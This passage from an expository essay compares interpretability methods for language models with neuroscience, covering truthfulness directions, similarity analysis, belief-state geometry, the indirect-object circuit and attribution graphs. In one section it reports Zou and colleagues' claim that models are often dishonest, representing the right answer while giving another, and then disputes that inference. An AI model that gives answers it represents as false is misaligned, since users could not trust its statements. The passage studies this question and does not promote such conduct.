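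Zou and colleagues built linear artificial tomography (LAT), their method for finding concepts, around this analysis and modelled it on brain imaging. The researcher writes prompts that vary in the concept, for example by asking the model to consider how truthful a statement is, and records the activation vector for each prompt, usually at its last token. The researcher then subtracts the vectors of paired prompts and computes the first principal component of the differences, which is a direction in activation space. The dot product of this direction with a new activation vector gives a score for the concept. Between 5 and 128 prompts are usually enough.

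Subtraction removes whatever the paired prompts have in common, but the order of subtraction matters because PCA first removes the average difference. Suppose the first coordinate represents honesty, the second represents something irrelevant, and the differences between honest and dishonest runs are (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0). After PCA removes it, only the second coordinate varies, so the method returns the irrelevant direction. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every second difference. The differences become (4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, −1) and (−4, 1), their average is zero, and the first component is the honesty direction. PCA doesn't determine which end of that direction is honest, so they use some labelled examples to set the sign and choose the layer.

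Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average when answers were scored by the probability the model gave them. Asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised this to 47%, and scoring the answers with LAT directions raised it to between 57% and 61%. However, one of the three LAT directions for the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than asking that model. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models are often dishonest, because they represent the right answer and give another. The activations do contain information about correctness that the usual scoring misses. But for the models to be dishonest, they must also treat this direction as their own estimate of the truth, and the accuracy of a readout cannot establish that they do.

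Zou and colleagues' own classification of evidence makes room for this objection. A readout gives only a correlation. Manipulation means strengthening or weakening the activity to see whether behaviour changes, and termination means removing it to see whether the model needs it. Recovery means removing the concept completely and then restoring only the identified activity, to see whether that is sufficient. To remove a direction v from an activation R, they subtract the part of R that lies along it:

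R′ = R − (R·v / |v|²) v

If R = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing R's component along v leaves (0, 4). In experiments that added directions instead, a fixed vector worked less well than one computed for each input from the difference between two runs with opposite instructions. This suggests that one direction per concept is only an approximation.

### Comparing similarities instead of neurons

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures how dissimilar the activity vectors are for every pair of stimuli. With 50 prompts, this gives a table of 1,225 numbers. A researcher can correlate the table from a monkey's cortex with the table from a language model, even though no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the method suits the residual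 stream, where individual coordinates have no special status in principle.

Noise makes brain patterns look further apart than they are, because two noisy measurements of the same pattern never match exactly. Neuroscientists correct for this with independent repeats. Transformers don't need this correction, but they can violate the assumption that no small group of units dominates the measurement. Coordinates of the residual stream have no limit comparable to a biological neuron's maximum firing rate. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found in 2021 that one to three coordinates often dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's vectors.

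For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Without the first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If the first coordinate is close to 100 for every prompt, the cosines between prompts will all be close to 1, and even prompts whose other coordinates are perpendicular will differ from identical ones only in the fourth decimal place. A common remedy is to subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation before computing the cosines.

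Models need some of these large coordinates, even though they carry little information about the prompt. Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that some hardly change with the input, and that setting them to zero breaks a model, while setting them to their average leaves it working almost normally. Standardising also has a drawback, because it gives equal weight to coordinates that later layers barely read. With a transformer, a researcher can avoid the arbitrary choice by multiplying each vector by the weight matrix of the component that reads it and comparing the results. In the example above, a component that ignores the first coordinate receives two perpendicular inputs. Neuroscientists rarely know the synaptic weights well enough to do this.

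### Intrinsic dimension and manifold capacity

PCA counts straight directions and can overstate how many variables are involved. A helix extends in three dimensions, yet a single number gives the position of any point on it. Estimates of intrinsic dimension recover the smaller number from how crowded each point's neighbourhood is. If doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, the data are locally one-dimensional, and if it quadruples the number, they are two-dimensional. The Levina–Bickel estimator uses the distances T₁ to T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

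d = (k − 1) / [ log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1)) ]

Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give 2/(1.39 + 0.69), or about 0.96. The researcher averages such estimates over many points.

In the reasoning traces that Anderson recorded from two Llama models, the intrinsic dimension was about 20 to 25 in every domain and at both model sizes. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance was much larger and varied more. For legal reasoning, it fell from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 274 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The number stayed at 501 for mathematics and barely changed for science, from 237 to 235. Anderson interprets this as a kind of crystallisation in law but not in mathematics.

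The repeated 501 is suspicious because two subjects, and two models with vectors of different lengths, are unlikely to need exactly the same number of components. A cap in the calculation, such as a limit of 500 components, would easily produce it. If there was a cap, the figure for mathematics only means "more than 500", and we can't tell from it whether the larger model changed anything. The estimator also assumes that the points are independent samples from a smooth surface, but vectors from successive tokens of one text are related.

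Anderson also trained a network to predict a trace's final vector from its beginning. On legal questions, the predicted vectors led to the right answer 63.6% of the time, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. He suggests that models might skip reasoning steps where the geometry is favourable. But this accuracy depends on a separate decoder he trained to turn the vectors into answers. The result indicates that the start of a legal trace already contains information about the answer, but a model that skipped the steps and still answered correctly would be stronger evidence for his suggestion.

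Manifold capacity connects geometry to what a linear readout can do. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky developed the theory in 2018. They treat all the activity vectors for one category, such as every view of a dog, as a manifold, and ask how many categories a readout can sort into two groups when someone assigns the groups at random. For single points in N dimensions, the limit is about 2N. If each manifold instead extends without limit in D directions, the readout has to ignore all of them, which uses up D dimensions per manifold. The limit P then satisfies

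P = 2(N − PD), so P = 2N / (1 + 2D)

In 4,096 dimensions, a readout can classify about 8,192 points, 2,731 lines or 745 five-dimensional manifolds. Real categories have a limited extent, so the capacity for them falls between these cases.

Jonathan Mamou, Chung and colleagues applied the theory to BERT, GPT and other language models in 2020. Words with the same part of speech became easier to separate from other words in deeper layers, especially when the words were ambiguous, because the manifolds shrank, lost dimensions and became less correlated. Noise contributes to a manifold's size in a brain recording, but in a language model the size depends entirely on how varied the researcher's contexts are. A category sampled from 50 similar sentences will therefore seem to have a higher capacity than the same category sampled from sentences in 50 different genres.

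### One linear map for all the layers

Neuroscientists also fit linear rules that predict the next population state from the current one. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, do this along the depth axis. The name refers to a theory from 1931, according to which a nonlinear rule becomes linear if one tracks suitable functions of the state. The rule x → x², for example, doubles log x at every step. In practice, Kayal and Dashti track the activations themselves and look for the matrix A that minimises

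Σ | h(l+1) − A h(l) |²

over all layers and all prompts on one topic. If a one-dimensional state went through 1, 2 and 3, the best A would be 1.6, which predicts 1.6 and 3.2. The eigenvectors of A are the directions that the fitted map stretches or shrinks, and Kayal and Dashti call them modes.

They fitted Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, separately for each of 57 exam subjects, using 100 prompts per subject. On average, the predicted vector differed from the real one by 18% of its length. The fit explained about 99% of what they call variance in the interior layers, but none of it at the first layer. They conclude that the interior of the network is nearly linear.

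The 99% is less impressive when compared with a baseline in the same paper. On five subjects, the linear map had an average error of 0.190, while predicting no change in the vector gave an error of 0.245. Each layer adds a fairly small vector to a large one, so any method that copies its input will score well. The score is also relative to the vector's full length, so a few huge, nearly constant coordinates would raise it further. Kayal and Dashti's best nonlinear fit had an error of 0.64. That is worse than predicting no change, so the result is more likely due to a poor choice of nonlinear functions than to linearity.

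A single map A can fit all layers even though each layer has its own weights, provided that different layers keep their states in different directions. One large matrix can then contain a different rule for each layer. A good fit therefore does not mean that the layers do the same thing, and the eigenvalues of A do not show whether the stream converges.

For each subject, Kayal and Dashti used the space spanned by the 50 strongest modes as a fingerprint. When they split a subject's prompts into halves and fitted each half separately, the fingerprints matched 97% of the time. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. Kayal and Dashti interpret the fingerprint as a record of how the model processes a topic, but acknowledge that they did not compare it with simpler summaries, such as the average activation, or intervene on the modes.

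One result suggests that the dynamics add little. With all 100 modes, the match with the categories was still 72%, and a second measure of semantic agreement was 74% instead of 75%. The fingerprint then contains every direction the fitted map can produce, so it no longer matters which of them are eigenvectors. The subject seems to be identifiable mostly from where its activations lie, and much less from how the map moves them.

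### Waves and curves that appear in almost any data

PCA can also create the appearance of dynamics. Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that it yields oscillating components from data that change smoothly but don't oscillate. This happens because nearby moments in such data resemble each other and distant ones do not, and the directions that best summarise this pattern are waves of increasing frequency. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistics of the data, which need not match the explanation that seems most intuitive.

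In the simplest case, a random walk with many unrelated steps through a high-dimensional space, the first principal component follows half a cosine wave over time, the second a full wave, and the third one and a half waves. They account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. A transformer's residual stream is also a running sum, made up of what each layer adds, so we would expect it to trace a smooth curve through the layers in two principal components even if the additions were unrelated to each other.

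The remedy is to compare the data with artificial data that have only the simpler properties. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed such null models in 2017 for recordings from many neurons. Their artificial data keep the averages and the correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise random. In motor cortex, the evidence for dynamics was stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial data, so the simpler properties did not account for all of it.

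A suitable null model for a path through the layers would keep the length of each layer's addition and its similarity to neighbouring additions, but randomise the directions. Researchers can also analyse a copy of the network with random weights, or the same network at several points in training. The curved paths that Fernando and Guitchounts plotted in 2025 need such a comparison before their shape can count as evidence about computation.

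### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided the problem of finding shapes after the fact by predicting the shape first. They trained transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the symbols has to keep a probability for each hidden state. If η is the row of current probabilities and the matrix T(x) holds the probability of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the updated belief is

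η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

One such machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol, and starts again. Before seeing any symbols, an observer should consider all three stages equally likely. After seeing a 1 and then a 0, the observer should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. After a 0 and then a 1, the next symbol must be the random one. Under all three beliefs, the next symbol is 0 with probability one half, but the probabilities of later symbols differ. A system trained only to predict the next symbol might keep these beliefs distinct or merge them.

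In the first experiment, the machine had three hidden states, and the ideal beliefs formed a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations that matched the beliefs, and found the fractal there. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the shape from arbitrary data.

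In that machine, though, different beliefs also give different predictions for the next symbol, so a transformer that represented only its predictions could show a similar pattern. The second machine emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction with others. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed distances between predictions (R² = 0.31), so the transformer represented more than next-symbol prediction requires.

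Shai and colleagues found this second geometry only after joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. No component of a transformer receives such a vector, since each layer gets only the current state of the residual stream. The model may have used parts of the belief at different layers, but the complete shape appears only in the joined vector. Their evidence also comes from regression and its controls. They did not change the activations to represent a different belief and check whether the predictions changed to match.

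As in Anderson's reasoning traces, the points in the triangle come from final-layer vectors, which later positions cannot read. The transformer therefore has to compute each belief from the symbols and from what the lower layers stored, whereas the update equation derives it from the previous belief.

### A curve for counting characters

The next case has weaker theory but stronger causal evidence. In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where the line breaks fall, although it receives only tokens, not the page layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged its activations for each number of characters since the last line break, up to 150. The averages lie along a curve, and six dimensions capture about 95% of their variance.

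Averaging by a single variable always gives a one-parameter series of points, and a smooth series gives wavy principal components, so the curve alone would prove little. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the activity in the six-dimensional space worsened the prediction of line breaks much more than other predictions. Replacing that activity with the average for another count changed where the model predicted the line would end.

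They also traced how the model uses the curve. Certain attention heads compare the current character count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. Their weights rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up best with a slightly larger width, and a strong match signals that the end of the line is near. Later layers represent the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. This lets a single straight boundary separate cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't, such as a 9-character word with 8 characters left.

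Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation further by looking for text that would interfere with the counting heads. They found that inserting @@, which has a special role in listings of code changes, disrupted the model's estimate of where the line should end. They compare the effect to a visual illusion.

### Where a reasoning error shows up

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) tries to detect wrong answers from the change in activations between one layer and the next, instead of from the activations themselves. The subtraction is meant to remove stable information about wording and topic, which an ordinary probe may rely on. The later *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests how much information the subtraction loses. Llama 3.1 8B reads a question with each candidate answer in turn, and a detector uses the activations to choose the correct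 candidate.

After training on one set of science questions, a detector that used only the changes chose correctly 63.2% of the time on seven other benchmarks. A linear probe on a single layer reached 64.1%. The new detector, which combines the changes with two limited descriptions of position, reached 75.2%. One description replaces the state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. The other keeps the direction of the state in six middle and later layers but discards its length. Reading position from the middle third of the network worked best, and using all the layers was slightly worse.

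The layer-to-layer changes were therefore much more informative when combined with their starting positions. The detector only reads activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses this information. On three of four tests of factual accuracy, choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability worked better than using the detector.

### Words that a model is ready to use

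In July 2026 a larger group at Anthropic reported a result that starts from effects on the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activity that makes a model ready to say a particular word, now or later. They nudge the activation at layer l and position t and calculate how much the final vector changes at that position and all later ones. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

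J_l = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l), for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts J_l h into a ranked list of words using the model's usual method for turning vectors into tokens.

Averaging separates directions that generally make the model more likely to output a word from those that do so only in a particular context. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, its average effect is zero. If it raises the score by 2 in one and by 1 in the other, the average is 1.5, and the word appears in the lens. Neuroscientists have no equivalent of this calculation because it requires exact derivatives through every later connection.

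When the group asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. In the intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", along with words related to thought and consciousness. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers made little sense, and those from the last few layers showed the next token instead.

The group defines the J-space as the set of points in activation space that a small number of lens directions can produce with positive weights. The number is limited because there are more words than dimensions, so all the lens directions together may span the whole space. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can produce every point in the plane with positive weights, but if only one may be active at a time, the permitted points form three rays. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the group varies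 it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares language models with the brain using global workspace theory. People can describe, control and reason with a small part of their brain activity, while the rest goes on automatically. According to the theory, information becomes available for these uses when it enters a shared space that many specialised processes can read from. The J-lens finds what the model can report by construction, so the evidence for a workspace has to come from properties other than reportability.

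The most important evidence is causal. When the group suppressed the model's J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. The group could also swap an activation's coordinates along two word directions without changing anything perpendicular to both. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement.

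The workspace paper does not claim that the model has the brain's architecture. Information spreads within a single forward pass rather than through loops, there are no clearly separate input processors, and it is uncertain whether anything resembles "ignition", the sudden entry of content into the brain's workspace. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They mention that the Anthropic report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore expert criticism from people whose questions helped shape the report, and it does not replace a replication by another group.

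### What perfect recordings leave open

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several things that people mean when they say that activity r represents a feature s. Two of them use mutual information I(s; r), the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and entropy H, the total uncertainty:

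sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Activity is invariant if, for a given value of s, it does not depend on other features. It is functional if later processes use the information.

Sensitivity is almost useless for a transformer because its activations have no noise. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 equally likely statements, half of them true, and the model gives each a different activation vector. The vector identifies the statement, and therefore whether it is true. Sensitivity to truth is 1 bit out of 1, while specificity is 1 bit out of 10. But sensitivity to whether the statement has an even number of letters would also be perfect, even if the model never computes this. Pohl and colleagues note a similar problem in vision, where a sophisticated decoder can already find an object's category in early visual areas. Restricting the readout to be linear helps, because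 it tests whether the information is in a convenient form, but the model may still not use it.

Whether a representation appears invariant depends on the stimuli used to test it. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, in which all the ripe apples happen to be red. Activity that represents colour will then seem to represent ripeness. Similarly, if most false statements in a dataset contain the word "not", LAT may return a direction for negation. Researchers can avoid this by including true and false statements both with and without "not". This is much easier with a language model than with a monkey, because a model can process thousands of new prompts in an afternoon. Shai and colleagues could even run every possible input sequence. No complete set exists for ordinary language, so researchers can still miss confounds they haven't thought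 of.

Applying these methods to language models most improves tests of whether activity is functional. In 1990, neuroscientists stimulated cells in area MT that prefer one direction of motion, and monkeys became more likely to report that direction, but the electrode affected whatever cells were nearby. Gurnee and colleagues could change six chosen dimensions of Claude's activity and nothing else at that point. However, even such an exact change can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

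### Tools for either view

None of these methods requires the Hopfieldian view. He et al. place population geometry at Marr's level of algorithms and representations, alongside decoding and the reverse engineering of algorithms, and a Sherringtonian can use all of them. For example, a similarity table can help decide which components to examine more closely. The Hopfieldian also claims that the geometry explains the behaviour, while the components explain only the geometry.

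The counting study supports both sides of that claim. Two quantities lie on perpendicular axes, which explains why a straight boundary is enough, and a list of heads would not make this clear. But predicting the disruption by @@ required knowing what particular heads attend to, not just the curve.

Shai and colleagues have the stronger case for the Hopfieldian view, because they derived the geometry from the process that generates the data before they looked at any component. Any network that predicts the whole future of sequences from that process as well as possible has to distinguish the same beliefs, whatever its wiring. It doesn't have to arrange them linearly, so the linear arrangement in the experiment is a separate empirical finding. An intervention that moved the activity to another belief and produced the matching predictions, regardless of which heads had written that activity,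 would be direct evidence that the space explains the predictions.

The evidence for movement within spaces is weaker than the evidence for the spaces themselves, at least across layers. In the study of reasoning errors, layer-to-layer changes were a good guide only when combined with information about position, and the Koopman fingerprints did just as well when they no longer depended on the eigenvectors. A Hopfieldian account of a forward pass may therefore have to rely mostly on where the activity is at a given layer and what the next layers can read from it.

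## What counts as a connection: synaptic wiring and the residual stream

A transformer layer's connections to earlier layers affect what it can read from the residual stream, but "connection" means something different in a transformer than in a brain. Neuroscientists traditionally define a circuit by its synapses. At a chemical synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that crosses a narrow gap and acts on the next cell. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels let current pass directly between the cells. This definition suggests that two cells with no synapse between them can influence each other only through other cells.

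### Synapses and signals in a worm

Anatomists have applied this definition most thoroughly to *C. elegans*. The first nearly complete wiring diagram, published in 1986, came from electron micrographs of thin slices of the worm. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions among the worm's 302 neurons.

A wiring diagram may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit the neuron AIY by releasing glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides.

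In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly. They engineered worms so that light could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded calcium activity across the whole head. They held each worm still and activated a different neuron every 30 seconds, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds each time. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 of the 35,156 possible pairs among the head's 188 neurons, or about two thirds, counting each direction separately.

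Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. A response counts even if the signal travelled through other cells, and the shortest anatomical route between the two cells in a responding pair averaged 2.1 steps. Pairs with a direct synapse responded more often than pairs without one, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably failed to respond.

To include indirect routes in the comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts to set the strengths of connections and gene expression to set their signs. Across all pairs, the simulated responses had an R² below zero, so they fitted the measurements worse than a single average value for every pair. When they adjusted the strengths and signs to match the measurements without adding connections, the fit improved but was still poor.

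Some of the missing signals don't use synapses. Neurons also release peptides that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, and based on the wiring diagram, URX, ADL and AWB neurons should not respond to it. All three types responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release peptides in this way. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses.

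The comparison may understate how well the wiring predicts signalling. The simulation relied on assumptions about timescales that may be wrong, and the engineered worms were less healthy than ordinary ones, crawling at about 0.02 millimetres per second instead of 0.15. Still, the missing responses between neurons with direct synapses don't depend on the simulation, and the measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* similarly reports that the groups of neurons that synchronise in simulations based on the wiring differ from the groups in the measured signalling, although the two analyses covered slightly different sets of neurons.

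### One shared vector instead of wires

Attention heads in a transformer have no dedicated connections to one another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between all the layers.

The strength of a link between two components still follows from their weights. Suppose an early component computes a number a and adds it to the stream along a direction w. The stream is then

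h = a w + everything else

A later component takes the dot product of the stream with its own read direction r:

r·h = a (r·w) + r·(everything else)

The early component therefore contributes a times r·w to the later one's input. The number r·w acts like the weight of a wire between them, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual weight because the model does not store it. Components that write and read many numbers at once use matrices instead of single directions. If the early component writes with the matrix W_O and the later one reads with the matrix W_I, the virtual weight is the product W_I W_O.

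Suppose a head writes along (1, 0, 0). A later head that reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0) receives its output with strength 0.6. Another later head that reads along (0, 0, 1) receives it with strength 0, so it does not communicate directly with the first head even though they share the same stream.

Now rotate the whole space by 90 degrees in its first two coordinates. The write direction becomes (0, 1, 0), and the read directions become (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The strengths are still 0.6 and 0, because rotating two directions together leaves their dot product unchanged. A virtual weight is thus independent of the coordinates that training happened to produce. (Layers read a rescaled copy of the stream, so the actual contribution also varies by a scaling factor from one input to the next.)

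A virtual weight describes only the direct link. Suppose a third head lies between the other two, receives the first head's output with strength 0.5, and passes it on to the last head with strength −0.8. The indirect route contributes 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, which reduces the total effect from 0.6 to 0.2. Randi and colleagues measured such total effects in the worm but could not isolate the direct part. Researchers can calculate both in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons mainly clear information from the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

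The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of layers and heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. There are 66 ways to choose two layers and 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads for each choice, which makes 9,504 pairs. The later head in each pair can receive the earlier one's output through its queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible links between heads, not counting links that involve MLP neurons.

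Very few of these links have a strength of exactly zero. Elhage and colleagues score a link between whole heads by the size of the product matrix relative to the sizes of its factors:

score = ‖W_I W_O‖ / (‖W_I‖ ‖W_O‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. In a 768-dimensional stream like GPT-2 small's, two randomly oriented matrices would typically score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected by chance. An anatomist can often say whether two cells share a synapse, but a researcher studying a transformer has to decide how far above chance a score must be to count as a connection.

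### Links that change with the text

A virtual weight between components at the same token position is the same for every input, apart from rescaling. Links between positions depend on attention. If A(i, j) is the proportion of attention that a head at position i gives to position j, the head's output there is

output(i) = Σ A(i, j) W_O W_V h(j), summed over positions j ≤ i

Training fixes W_V and W_O, which determine what the head moves and where in the stream it writes the result, while the text determines A. Suppose a head could carry the output of a component at position 5 to a component at position 9 with strength 0.5. If the head gives position 5 a proportion of 0.88, the link has a strength of 0.44. If a different sentence lowers the proportion to 0.12, the strength falls to 0.06.

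Biological connections change too. In a small group of neurons that controls the crab's stomach, chemical modulators strengthen some connections and weaken others, in effect selecting one of several circuits that the wiring allows. A transformer recalculates the links between positions at every attention layer for each new token, based on the current contents of the residual stream.

Earlier heads can therefore change what information a later head moves, through a link into its values, or where it attends, through a link into its queries or keys. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found an important example of a link into keys. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", and later "Mr" appears again. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" carries the information that "Mr" came before. At the second "Mr", a head in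 the next layer attends to the position preceded by "Mr", which holds "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on having learned which words usually follow each other.

### The indirect-object circuit

The classic circuit in a trained language model involves both kinds of link. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it does this. They measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the model converts scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e³·⁵⁶).

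They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but gave chosen later components the output that one head had produced for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Other heads still received the head's original output. If the score difference fell, the link between the head and the chosen components mattered.

The circuit that they found has four main steps:

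1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, with the help of heads that copy information about each token to the next position.
2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect this information through their values.
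3. The S-inhibition heads write to the stream in directions that the name-mover heads read through their queries. This turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
4. The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The message in step 3 mostly points to the position of the first "John", though it also contains some information about which name to avoid. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information coming from the heads in step 1, the score difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they tampered with the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

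They also tested directly whether the name movers copy names. They passed the vector for a name through one of these heads' W_O W_V matrix, as if the head were attending only to that name, and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The whole circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the score of the correct name and some that take over only when the usual name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the original score difference. An accurate circuit should also respond as the full model does when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for difficult sets, they found some for which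 circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. They also left the MLPs in place without analysing them, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made the model rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

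GPT-2 small's success rate on the task depends on how success is defined. "Mary" scored higher than "John" in 99.3% of the original test sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at 79.7%. The lower figure probably also requires "Mary" to score higher than every other word. The circuit mainly explains how the model ranks one name above the other, and explains much less about why it predicts a name at all.

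### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large and can do unrelated jobs in different texts, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the circuits in *Circuit Tracing* from features. They used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

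The result for a single prompt is an attribution graph, in which the nodes include features, input tokens and possible output tokens. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. It adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the stream and through attention heads, that don't pass through another feature. If two source features have activities of 3 and 2 and virtual weights of 0.6 and −0.5, they contribute 1.8 and −1.0. Their total is 0.8, so a target feature with a threshold of 0.5 becomes active.

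This simple addition is possible because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values computed for the prompt. They also add nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. A complete graph can contain millions of links even for a short prompt, so they prune it. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

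One example from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and from there to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has hardly any effect in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by influencing attention patterns.

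Freezing attention makes the graph leave out something important. For the sentence about Mary and John, the graph would show information moving from "Mary" to the output, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". That choice depends on the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The transcoder is also only an approximation. When Ameisen and colleagues used their largest one in place of the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. This test excluded tokens that were very easy to predict and tokens that the original model got wrong. For an individual graph, adding error nodes makes the output match exactly, but the mechanism may still differ. In toy models with known wiring, cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a few direct links, because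 a sparsity penalty favors short descriptions.

To check a graph, the researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In most of their tests, the changes broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making the graphs, which it said partially reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended the method.

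### Weights that reflect only interference

An attribution graph covers one prompt. It would be more useful to read the virtual weights between features once and learn how they interact in every text, but superposition makes this difficult. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the virtual weight is −0.5 between a component that writes along one feature's direction and a component that reads along another's. This weight is there even if the link has no use, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

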